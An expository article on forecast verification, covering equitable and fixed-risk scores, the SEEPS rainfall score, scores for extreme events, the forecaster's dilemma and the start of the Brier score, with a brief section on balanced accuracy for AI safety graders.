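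Gandin and Murphy had hoped to avoid such distortions. They criticized other scores for encouraging forecasters to predict near-normal conditions more often than they occur. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) tested for this bias using simulated forecasters whose probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Forecasters who named the category containing their average expectation chose the middle category too often, but those who aimed for the best Gerrity score chose it too rarely, especially when the forecasts were uncertain. Taggart and Loveday conclude that equitable scores don't in general remove bias.

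### Objections from the Australian weather service

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, argue that equitable scores are unsuitable for many warning services. Their main worry is that when an event has a base rate below 1%, the score encourages warnings at a 1% chance, as derived above, and the resulting false alarms could destroy public trust.

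They also object that the threshold keeps moving. Nobody knows the base rate of a season until it is over, so a forecaster who wants the best score has to keep estimating it. The forecaster might warn at 5% at first and at 2% later, although nothing has changed for the public. Fixing the base rate in advance from past records would stop this, but the score would no longer be exactly equitable.

They also object that Gandin and Murphy's scores penalize misses and false alarms equally, although the two rarely do equal harm. Gandin and Murphy's version of the Peirce score does deduct 1 point for either error, but for Finley's tornadoes it also gives 54 points for a hit and only 0.02 for a correct negative. Compared with a correct forecast, a miss therefore loses the forecaster 55 points and a false alarm about 1. In effect, a missed tornado is penalized 54 times as heavily as a false alarm.

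That might be reasonable for tornadoes, but the number comes from how often they occur, not from the damage they do. If Finley had used larger districts or longer forecast periods, the base rate would have been higher and the score would have penalized each miss less.

### Scores with a fixed level of risk

Taggart and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first and then using a score consistent with it, a method they call the fixed-risk multicategorical framework (FIRM). For a yes-or-no warning, the service chooses a number α between 0 and 1. The penalty is α points for a miss, 1 − α for a false alarm, and zero for a correct forecast.

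If the chance of the event is q, the expected penalty is q × α for not warning and (1 − q) × (1 − α) for warning. Warning has the lower expected penalty when q is greater than 1 − α. With α = 0.9, the penalty for a miss is nine times that for a false alarm, and the matching directive is "warn if the chance exceeds 10%".

If protection against an event costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth paying for when the chance of the event exceeds C/L. A service whose users face this choice should therefore set α to 1 − C/L.

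Here are the total penalties for Finley's table under three values of α. Lower is better.

| α | Warn above | Finley | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47.5 | 25.5 | 1,376 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27.9 | 45.9 | 275.2 |
| 0.982 | 1.8% | 23.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

The first row is equivalent to percent correct, and "always no" again scores best. In the last row, 1 − α equals the base rate, and the two constant forecasts receive the same penalty. Finley's penalty is 52.3% lower than theirs, which matches his Peirce score of 0.523. Equitability is therefore a special case of the fixed-risk method, with the threshold set to the base rate.

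For any other α, the constant forecasts get different penalties, so the method is not equitable, which makes it harder to tell whether a given penalty is good. Taggart and Loveday suggest comparing forecasters with the best constant forecast for the purpose in question. They see no reason to treat all constant forecasts as equally bad, because some are better calibrated than others.

Taggart and colleagues tried the method on daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years. The thresholds were 50 mm and 100 mm, with four times as much weight on the higher one, and α was 0.75. The matching directive was to forecast the highest category with more than a 25% chance of being reached or exceeded.

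An automated system did about as well as the official forecasts, which meteorologists had edited, and the small difference was not statistically significant. But misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecasts' penalty. There were 524 occasions with more than 50 mm of rain. The automated system issued 433 warnings, and the meteorologists issued 877.

On the published counts, the best constant forecast, which was never to warn, would have incurred 735 penalty points. The automated system incurred 555 and the meteorologists 567, which is 24% and 23% fewer.

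The method's main drawback is that someone has to choose α, and a public warning service has many users with different needs. Taggart and colleagues recommend consulting the community and accept that a range of values may be suitable. A weather service using the Peirce score doesn't have to make this choice, which is convenient when nobody knows how the forecasters chose their forecasts or what the users stand to lose. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) give up on equitability in probability forecasts but still consider it highly relevant for yes-or-no forecasts.

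### The same score for AI graders

In machine learning, the Peirce score is usually called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of non-events that a system classifies correctly. It equals (J + 1)/2, so the two scores always rank systems in the same order. A system that gives the same answer every time has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing AI graders. Most of them work at Meta, which develops language models. Their paper cites Youden's 1950 article but no weather research, so the comparison with forecasting does not come from them.

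They consider a grader that labels each output of a language model, for example as breaking a safety rule or not. Developers use the labels to estimate how often each model breaks the rule. If the true share of violations is x, the share that the grader reports is

hit rate × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

The reported difference between two models' shares is therefore J times the true difference. With J = 0.6, a true difference of 10 percentage points is reported as 6. A grader that always gives the same label has J = 0, so it reports no difference between any models.

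One of their examples has 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% are violations. Grader A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable outputs. Grader B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has the higher accuracy (90% versus 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 versus 0.49). A grader that never reported a violation would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%, just as "always no" was more accurate than Finley's forecasts.

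Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better grader, but the J values make the case for it look stronger than it is. J measures how much of the true difference between two models appears in a grader's results. A comparison also depends on random noise, which grader A's many false alarms increase. By a standard calculation, at this rate of violations developers would need almost the same number of outputs with either grader to detect a given difference.

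In their second example, 20% of outputs are violations. Grader A catches 25% of them with a few false alarms, and grader B catches 20% with none. A again has the higher J, 0.225 to 0.20. But this time B does better in the same calculation, because developers would need about a third more outputs with A.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used a metric to choose the best of three graders for ranking five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best grader 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. The simulation drew hit rates and false alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the graders were worse than guessing. Real graders are probably better than that and closer together in quality, so the advantage of balanced accuracy might be different for them.

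J also matters for correcting a grader's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's error rates on outputs that people have labeled, and then calculating

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / J

In the first example, grader A flags 19.6% of all outputs. Subtracting its false alarm rate of 14.5% and dividing by 0.614 gives 8.3%, the correct share. For a constant grader, the formula would divide by 0, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If J is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the reported share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one.

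The objection about tornado warnings also applies to some uses of graders. Collot and colleagues advise setting a grader's cutoff where J is highest. If 8.3% of outputs are violations, this means flagging every output with more than an 8.3% chance of being a violation. False alarms do little harm if developers only want to compare models and can correct the totals. They matter much more if each flag blocks an answer or lowers a reward in training. Collot and colleagues accept that some uses call for other priorities, and advise looking at both error rates as well as the combined score.

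## Rainfall at the European weather centre: an equitable score built for daily use

Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built an equitable score to find out whether the centre's daily rain forecasts were improving. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues named it the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS) in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (2010). It measures error, so lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and every constant or random forecast has an expected score of 1.

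### Why rain is hard to score

The share of dry days varies from place to place. Only 10% of July days are dry in Baoshan, China, but 80% of May days are dry in Formosa, Argentina. A forecaster in Formosa could be right four days out of five in May by always saying "dry".

A few wet days bring far more rain than the rest. One cloudburst, or one faulty gauge report, can outweigh months of ordinary days in a score such as the mean squared error. Because 10 mm is routine in some climates and exceptional in others, an average error in millimetres mostly reflects the wettest places.

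Rodwell and colleagues adopted a remedy from seasonal forecasting and measured errors by how unusual the rainfall amounts are locally. In Balmoral, Belgium, 73% of October days have at most 2.5 mm of rain and 82% have at most 5 mm. If the forecast was 2.5 mm and 5 mm fell, the error is 0.82 − 0.73, or 0.09. If the forecast was 5 mm and more fell, the error is at most 1 − 0.82, or 0.18, however extreme the downpour.

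It was unclear how to apply this to exact amounts when so many days have no rain at all, so they used categories instead.

### Three categories and an error matrix

SEEPS sorts each 24-hour total into one of three categories:

- Dry: no more than 0.2 mm.
- Light: the lower two-thirds of wet days.
- Heavy: the upper third of wet days.

The boundary between light and heavy rain comes from each station's own records for that month, so light days are always twice as common as heavy ones. In Europe it is usually between 3 and 10 mm, so "heavy" includes a lot of moderate rain. Making the two categories equally common would have lowered the boundary further (from 6.0 to 2.4 mm for Grenoble in June), and Rodwell and colleagues wanted to set the forecasts a harder task.

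Let p₁ be the local chance of a dry day and p₃ the chance of a heavy one. The errors are:

| Forecast | Dry occurs | Light occurs | Heavy occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 0 | ½ × 1/(1 − p₁) | ½ × (1/p₃ + 1/(1 − p₁)) |
| Light | ½ × 1/p₁ | 0 | ½ × 1/p₃ |
| Heavy | ½ × (1/p₁ + 1/(1 − p₃)) | ½ × 1/(1 − p₃) | 0 |

Since a third of wet days are heavy, p₃ is (1 − p₁)/3, and the whole matrix depends only on the chance of a dry day. If half of all days are dry, a third are light and a sixth are heavy, and the errors become:

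| Forecast | Dry occurs (1/2) | Light occurs (1/3) | Heavy occurs (1/6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The three constant forecasts then have the same expected error:

always "dry": 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 = 1

always "light": 1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 1

always "heavy": 1/2 × 1.6 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1

This works in any climate because the matrix combines two yes-or-no forecasts, "Will it rain?" and "Will the rain be heavy?" For each question, the penalty for a miss is 1 divided by twice the chance of the event, and the penalty for a false alarm is 1 divided by twice the chance of a non-event. A forecast that never changes therefore has an expected error of ½ on each question and 1 in total. A forecast of "dry" on a day of heavy rain gets both questions wrong, so its error is the sum of the two penalties.

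The penalties depend heavily on how often a place is dry. Where 85% of days are dry, the penalty is 13.33 for forecasting dry weather before heavy rain, but only 0.59 for forecasting light rain on a dry day. Where 10% of days are dry, the penalties for the same two errors are 2.22 and 5.00. ECMWF's four-day forecast for 16 December 2008 predicted drizzle over large parts of northern Europe that stayed dry. Dry December days are uncommon there, so these errors drew large penalties and contributed to one of the year's worst scores for Europe.

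### The other requirements

Equitability leaves one choice open, the weight given to each of the two questions. If the question about heavy rain had no weight, a model that never forecast heavy rain could get a perfect score. If it had all the weight, the score would not penalise confusing dry days with light rain. Rodwell and colleagues chose equal weights, so a model that never forecasts "heavy", or never forecasts "dry", has an expected error of at least 0.5. They hoped this would push developers toward models that produce every kind of weather. This minimum has little effect on a model whose error is already above 0.5, and in 2008 the error of ECMWF's forecasts was below 0.5 only for the first two days ahead.

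They also wanted a score that developers could not improve by hedging. Their test was to take some "dry" forecasts at random and change them to "light", without any new insight into the weather. Each change alters the expected error by

(share of "dry" forecasts that come true − p₁) / (2 × p₁ × (1 − p₁))

If half of all days are dry and 70% of "dry" forecasts come true, changing a "dry" forecast to the neighbouring category adds 0.4 to its expected error. The change lowers the expected error only if "dry" forecasts come true less often than dry days occur, which would take a very poor model. The same holds for the other changes between neighbouring categories. But Rodwell and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover someone who picks out particular forecasts to change, for example by correcting the model's output afterwards.

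"Stable" in the name SEEPS refers to random variation in the score. SEEPS has the same expected skill as the Gerrity score for three categories, and both show the same difference between two models that forecast the same days. But a perfect forecaster always gets a SEEPS of 0, whereas its Gerrity score depends on how many rare events happened to occur. SEEPS is therefore steadier from year to year when its error is below 0.5. Above 0.5 the Gerrity score is steadier, and ECMWF's four-day forecasts had an error of about 0.6. Rodwell and colleagues thought this disadvantage of SEEPS would matter less as forecasts improved.

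All this had several costs:

- Deserts and dry seasons: SEEPS leaves out stations where more than 85% of days are dry, because a few enormous penalties would dominate the average. In July and August this removes much of southern Europe.
- Extremes: 10 mm and 100 mm usually count as the same category, so SEEPS can't show whether a model predicts floods.
- Detail: the researchers' original plan allowed for more categories, but no more than three could satisfy it and be equitable.
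- A score of 0 in practice: a gauge measures rain at one point and a model predicts an average over a grid square. When Rodwell and colleagues treated averages from a dense network of European gauges as a perfect forecast, the error was still 0.20 for 25 km squares and 0.28 for 80 km squares.

Gauges are also missing from the oceans and large areas of land. *Using SEEPS with a TRMM-Derived Climatology to Assess Global NWP Precipitation Forecast* (Milton, North and Mittermaier, 2022) instead relies on satellite estimates, which cover almost the whole globe but have their own biases.

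### Two days gained in 14 years

Rodwell and colleagues calculated SEEPS for ECMWF's forecasts from 1995 to 2008, using about 2,000 stations a day outside the tropics. They gave less weight to stations with many close neighbours, so that densely monitored regions wouldn't dominate. For each year, they worked out how many days ahead the centre could forecast before the error reached 0.6. That range grew by about two days over the 14 years.

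Some of the gain might have come from the roughly hundredfold growth in the observational data available for starting a forecast. Rodwell and colleagues tested this with forecasts from ERA-Interim, which had rerun the same years with a single version of the model at a fixed resolution. These forecasts used the growing supply of data but none of the improvements to the forecasting system, and their scores hardly changed. They concluded that the lasting gain came from better model physics, finer resolution and better methods for using observations.

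This is good evidence that more data alone did little to improve rain forecasts. The observations may still have mattered, because the improved system might have needed them to do as well as it did. Rodwell and colleagues also said that newer instruments, aimed more directly at water in the atmosphere, might have a larger effect.

The rerun forecasts also helped explain a bump in the European scores around 2003. The bump appeared in both sets of forecasts, so it came from the weather and not from changes to the model. The dry weather of that summer's heatwave had been unusually easy to predict.

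Progress from one year to the next was usually too small to distinguish from chance. Testing two versions of the model on the same days was much more sensitive. In a trial of 320 forecasts from 2009, the newer version scored better at every range, and the difference was statistically significant at six of them.

### Current use, including for AI weather models

ECMWF made SEEPS one of its supplementary headline scores on the advice of a committee sub-group. It also used SEEPS to compare five global weather models with rain gauges in *Intercomparison of global model precipitation forecast skill*. SEEPS is still one of the headline scores, according to *SEEPS4ALL* (Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues, 2026). ECMWF also includes it in the *Scorecard* for a new version of its AI weather model, which covers January to March 2026.

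AI developers also adopted the score. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, uses SEEPS for rain because squared error favours blurred forecasts, though it uses squared error for its other headline tests of single forecasts. ECMWF's physics-based model came first on SEEPS and blurrier forecasts did worse, but the order was reversed on squared error. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI model from Google DeepMind, added SEEPS because its other measures might not reflect real skill at forecasting rain.

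*WeatherBench 2* and *GenCast* both took their "observed" rain from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather produced partly by a model. ERA5 doesn't use rain-gauge readings directly and often differs from them considerably. *WeatherBench 2* calls its rain test a placeholder until better data is available, and *GenCast* also expresses doubts about the data. A good SEEPS score in these tests therefore shows that a model agrees with ERA5, but not necessarily that it predicted the rain that fell.

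Ben-Bouallègue and colleagues have since published gauge readings and local climate statistics for 10,705 stations, nearly all in Europe, together with code to calculate the score. In their example, ECMWF's AI model beat its physics-based model at every range up to ten days. The example covers only one season, summer 2024, on one continent, but it compares the forecasts with real gauge readings.

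For probability forecasts, Ben-Bouallègue and colleagues recommend a relative of SEEPS called the diagonal score, which is both equitable and proper. Taggart and Loveday show that an honest forecast and a misleading one can have the same expected diagonal score. Suppose temperatures average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster expects 28 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. The forecaster would expect the same score whether they stated a standard deviation of 1, 4 or 9.

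### Wetter forecasts in dry climates, drier ones in wet climates

Taggart and Loveday's main criticism of SEEPS is that the best forecast depends on the local climate as well as on the coming weather. Suppose a forecaster believes that there is a 40% chance of a dry day, a 50% chance of light rain and a 10% chance of heavy rain. The expected errors in three climates are:

| Share of days that are dry | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "light" | Forecast "heavy" | Best forecast |
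| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 | Dry |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Light |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | Heavy |

In the driest climate, the best forecast is "heavy", although it will be wrong nine times out of ten. The reason is the same as for the Peirce score, where saying "yes" improves the expected score whenever the chance of an event exceeds its base rate. Heavy rain normally falls there on 6.7% of days, so a 10% chance is high enough to justify forecasting it.

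The category boundaries also differ between climates, so Taggart and Loveday repeated the comparison in millimetres. They imagined a weather system that gives nine places the same 65% chance of any rain and 23% chance of more than 5 mm. To get the best SEEPS score, a forecaster should predict more than about 6 mm where it normally rains on 40% of days or fewer, and no rain where it normally rains on 70% or more.

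They conclude that SEEPS favours a model that produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones, and that users couldn't interpret such forecasts without knowing the local climate. Rodwell and colleagues had presented the same feature as an advantage, arguing that heavy penalties for wrongly forecasting the usual weather should encourage developers to build models that can also produce unusual weather.

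The criticism is correct about the incentive, but it rests on mathematics and an imaginary weather system, not on a real model that drifted in this direction. The incentive probably matters little when ECMWF compares successive versions of a physics-based model that nobody has tuned to SEEPS. It would matter more if developers trained an AI model on the score or used it to choose among many versions.

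Taggart and Loveday also object to calling SEEPS "resistant to hedging", because the score influences which category a forecaster chooses. They would rather drop the word "hedging" and state which forecast gets the best expected score. *WeatherBench 2* uses the word in another sense, to mean smooth forecasts.

As one alternative, they suggest scores for which the best forecast is the expected amount of rain. Expected amounts can be added up over several days or over a river basin, and they don't depend on what is normal locally. But the strictest scores of this kind favour smooth forecasts, and *WeatherBench 2* was meant to avoid favouring them. A fixed-risk score with the same three categories as SEEPS would be less strict, because it checks only whether the forecast is in the right category.

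Like most fixed-risk scores, it would not be equitable. In one version, an error of one category counts as ½, an error of two counts as 1, and the best forecast is the category that contains the median. Where 80% of days are dry, always forecasting "dry" has an expected error of 0.13, compared with 0.87 for always forecasting "heavy".

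## Rare events: a score that gave full marks for always sounding the alarm

SEEPS can't show whether a model predicts floods. Peirce's or Gilbert's score could be used for this by treating "more than 100 mm of rain" as a yes-or-no event, but both scores approach 0 as the event gets rarer, even if the forecasts are far better than chance. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) warned in *The extreme dependency score* that this makes extremes look impossible to forecast. They proposed a score that doesn't shrink as events get rarer, but it gives a perfect result to anyone who always forecasts the event.

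### Why most scores shrink

Let p be the base rate, and suppose a forecaster predicts the event exactly as often as it occurs. Hits then make up a share p of all cases if the forecasts are perfect, but only p² if they are random. Stephenson and colleagues assume that real forecasts usually fall in between, with a share of hits roughly proportional to p^k, where k is between 1 and 2.

Here is how an invented forecaster with a share of hits of exactly p^1.25 would score:

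| Base rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Percent correct, as a fraction | 0.91 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| Peirce score | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Equitable threat score | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Odds ratio, ad/(bc) | 25 | 66 | 263 | 1,234 |
| Extreme dependency score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, this forecaster catches one event in ten, while random forecasts would catch one in 10,000. Yet its Peirce score is only 0.10. The low score is justified, since the forecaster misses nine events in ten, but it is hard to tell a good system from a poor one when both score close to 0.

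As events become rarer, percent correct approaches 1 because nearly every case is a correct negative. The odds ratio grows without limit, which makes the forecaster appear to improve. Göber, Wilson and colleagues used a measure based on the odds ratio in 2004 and concluded that rain forecasts had more skill for extreme amounts than for ordinary ones. Two scores can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts.

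### Measuring how fast the hits disappear

The extreme dependency score (EDS) is

EDS = 2 ln((a + c)/n) / ln(a/n) − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm, (a + c)/n is the base rate and a/n is the share of hits. If the share of hits is p^k, then ln(a/n) is k times ln p, and the score simplifies to 2/k − 1. Perfect forecasts have k = 1 and score 1. Random forecasts have k = 2 and score 0, provided that they predict the event as often as it occurs. The formula comes from statisticians who wanted to measure whether two quantities tend to be extreme at the same time.

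Stephenson and colleagues tested the EDS on 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, made between 1998 and 2003. They compared these with persistence forecasts based on the previous six hours. As they raised the rainfall threshold, the Peirce score and the equitable threat score fell toward 0 for both sets of forecasts, but the EDS settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence.

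At these values, the Met Office's hit rate drops by about 40% each time the event becomes ten times rarer, and the hit rate of persistence forecasts drops by two-thirds. The hit rate of random forecasts would drop by 90%. A high EDS therefore means only that the hit rate falls slowly as events become rarer, and the forecasts may still miss most extreme events.

### A perfect score for always saying "yes"

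For Finley's tornado forecasts, the score is

2 ln(51/2,803) / ln(28/2,803) − 1 = 0.740

A forecaster who always predicts a tornado has 51 hits instead of 28. The two logarithms are then equal, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The 2,752 false alarms don't affect the score because the formula doesn't contain b.

Stephenson and colleagues knew that false alarms do not affect the score. They advised publishing it with the frequency bias, the number of events forecast divided by the number that occurred. Someone who always forecasts a tornado has a frequency bias of 55, which would make the trick obvious.

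They also adjusted the Eskdalemuir forecasts before scoring them. If 1% of observed totals were above a threshold, they counted the highest 1% of forecast totals as "yes" forecasts, regardless of the amounts forecast. This rule prevents forecasters from always saying "yes". But they described the EDS as less prone to hedging than many other scores, which isn't true without the adjustment.

Primo and Ghelli, who had used the score on ECMWF's rain forecasts, pointed out the fault in 2009. Ferro and Stephenson, who had helped propose the score, later worked out in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that the way to get the best expected EDS is to forecast the event whenever its chance is above zero, since a "yes" might add a hit and a false alarm doesn't lower the score.

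### Three repairs

Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth (2009), in *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts*, needed a score for comparing seven weather models with radar and laser measurements of clouds. They wanted one that works without first adjusting the forecasts, so they designed the symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS):

SEDS = ln((a + b)(a + c)/n²) / ln(a/n) − 1

The EDS compares the share of hits with p², the share expected by chance if the forecaster said "yes" as often as the event occurred. The SEDS replaces one factor of p with the forecaster's actual share of "yes" forecasts, (a + b)/n. If the forecaster always says "yes", that share is 1, the expression becomes ln p / ln p − 1, and the score is 0.

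Ferro and Stephenson thought the base rate was still a problem. In their example, a forecaster's hit rate stays at 55% and the false alarm rate at 5%, while the base rate rises from 10% to 30%. The EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34, and the SEDS from 0.59 to 0.56. Someone who tracked either score from year to year might think the forecaster had got worse, when the event had only become more common.

In 2011 they proposed two scores that use only the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. The first is the extremal dependence index (EDI):

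EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

This is the EDS with the base rate replaced by F. The two are almost equal when events are rare and the forecaster predicts them as often as they occur. The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) adds terms that make the score the same whether one defines the event as "tornado" or "no tornado":

SEDI = (ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)) / (ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H))

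The table shows how the four scores compare, using Finley's counts for the numbers:

| | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finley | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Best rule: warn if the chance exceeds | 0% | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| Can stay informative as events get rarer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent of the base rate | no | no | yes | yes |
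| Hard to hedge | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equitable in large samples | no | yes | yes | yes |

The EDI is "hard to hedge", but a forecaster can still get a high score by almost always predicting a tornado. Ferro and Stephenson note that the EDI equals 1 whenever there are no misses and the other three counts are above zero. Suppose someone forecasts a tornado in all but one of Finley's 2,803 cases and picks the exception at random. There is a 98.2% chance that the exception had no tornado, which gives an EDI of 1. Otherwise the EDI is −1, so the average is 0.96, well above Finley's 0.717. The EDI's equitability in large samples doesn't prevent this, because the result depends on a single "no" forecast.

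The SEDI avoids this because it is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. The drawback is that small samples of rare events often contain no hits or no misses, so the SEDI can't be calculated for them.

### Potential skill and actual skill

Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the forecasts before using even the two newer scores, so that the number of "yes" forecasts equals the number of events. This would rule out the forecaster who says "yes" 2,802 times. Finley's forecasts can't be adjusted this way, because he issued 100 tornado forecasts for 51 tornadoes and gave no probabilities that would show which 49 to remove.

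ECMWF can make the adjustment because its models forecast amounts. In *Verification of extreme weather events*, Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) used the SEDI to score forecasts of temperature, wind and rain in Europe. They defined an extreme as a value in the top 2% for that station and month. For each season, they moved the forecast threshold until there were as many misses as false alarms.

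They found that forecasts of these extremes had improved at least as much since 2002 as forecasts of ordinary weather. The SEDI still fell for rarer events, particularly beyond the top 5%. They took this as a real loss of skill, because the score doesn't automatically shrink as events get rarer. Going beyond the top 2% would have left too few cases for reliable results.

The adjustment also means that the SEDI measures potential skill. ECMWF's models predicted extreme winds too often for most of the period, so anyone who used the raw forecasts would have received too many warnings. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also calculated the forecasts' economic value, which needs no such adjustment but depends on how much users pay for protection and how much they could lose without it.

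Other researchers see no need for a special score. Ebert and Milne (2022) argue in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that only the Peirce score is adequate for events such as avalanches and tornadoes. They require a score to correct for chance, to judge forecasts against events rather than the reverse, and to penalize misses more than false alarms.

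In their example, two forecasters each have 5 hits, 500 correct negatives and 6 errors. The one with 1 miss and 5 false alarms gets a Peirce score of 0.82, and the one with 5 misses and 1 false alarm gets 0.50. The Heidke score is 0.62 for both.

But Ebert and Milne's list of skill scores leaves out the EDI and SEDI, which seem to meet the same three requirements. The forecaster with fewer misses also has the higher SEDI, 0.94 against 0.82. The Peirce score is easier to explain and still works if there are no hits or no misses, but the SEDI is more useful for checking whether forecasts stay skillful as events get rarer.

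### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it but rarely check what the same forecasters said on quiet days. Looking only at disasters counts hits and misses but leaves out false alarms, and a forecaster who always says "yes" has a hit rate of 100%. A web search test has the same flaw if every question needs a search, because it can't show whether a model also searches when it doesn't need to.

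*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this can discredit even the best forecasters. One of its examples is the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared them in 2015.

The problem also affects probability forecasts. Suppose the chance of a storm is 10% every day, and storms occur on 10 days out of 100. An honest forecaster always says 10% and an alarmist always says 90%. Each day's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a storm, 0 otherwise).

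| | Honest forecaster (10%) | Alarmist (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average penalty on the 10 storm days | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average penalty on all 100 days | 0.09 | 0.73 |

This penalty is proper when it covers every day, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. If it covers only storm days, they do best by always forecasting 100%, whatever they believe.

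Lerch and colleagues show the same effect with forecasts of a quantity. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best forecaster could predict a third of the variance, and the rest was noise. An alarmist had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
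| Best forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Alarmist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1. Much of that is unpredictable noise, so the best forecaster's average for those cases is only about 0.7. The alarmist's average is about 3.2, which happens to be closer to 2.1. If the outcomes were much more predictable, the best forecaster would beat the alarmist on the extreme cases too.

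### Focusing on extremes without ignoring quiet days

The remedy is to keep every day in the sample and change which part of the forecast counts. The continuous ranked probability score does this for forecasts that give a probability for every possible amount. It takes each threshold in turn, such as 1 mm or 50 mm of rain, and squares the difference between the stated chance of exceeding it and the outcome (1 or 0). The threshold-weighted version multiplies each result by a weight before adding them up:

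sum over all thresholds of weight × (stated chance − outcome)²

One can focus on heavy rain by setting the weight to 0 below 50 mm and to 1 above it. A dry day still counts, because a forecaster who gave heavy rain a 90% chance gets a large penalty. The score remains proper as long as the weights don't depend on the outcome. Multiplying the whole score by a weight that does, as when only disaster days count, makes it improper.

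When Lerch and colleagues gave weight only to the range of the highest 5% of outcomes, the best forecaster scored 0.018, the constant forecast 0.019 and the alarmist 0.575 (lower is better). The alarmist again came last, but the other two scored almost the same.

The choice of score also mattered for real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation, using data from 1985 to 2011. The model that predicted growth best across all quarters scored worse than a simpler one when only the weakest tenth or so of quarters counted. When they looked only at quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. The threshold-weighted score largely restored the original rankings and removed this odd result.

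*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) applies the score to a large set of AI weather forecasts, specifically to avoid rewarding models that overpredict extremes. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts that give a single number, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides one that also keeps every case in the sample.

Threshold weighting doesn't make up for a lack of extreme events. In simulations with 100 observations, Lerch and colleagues found that it was not consistently better than the ordinary score at identifying the better of two forecasts. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave extremes the smallest chance gets the best score, even if that chance was much too low. With too few extremes, the score therefore has the same bias toward "no" as percent correct.

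## Probability forecasts: the Brier score and the incentive to hedge

Unlike a yes-or-no forecast, a probability forecast can express a belief of 70%. Whether the forecaster states that belief depends partly on how forecasts are scored.

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, thought forecasters often chose their forecasts to suit the scoring system, because working out how a forecast will affect the score can be easier than analyzing the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He doubted that anyone could prevent it in general, but he saw a way to do so for probability forecasts. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, credits him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

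### Three penalties for a belief of 70%

Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Three scores for probability forecasts, each averaged over all the forecasts, are:

- Linear score: |p − x|
- Brier score: (p − x)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln p if the event occurs, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

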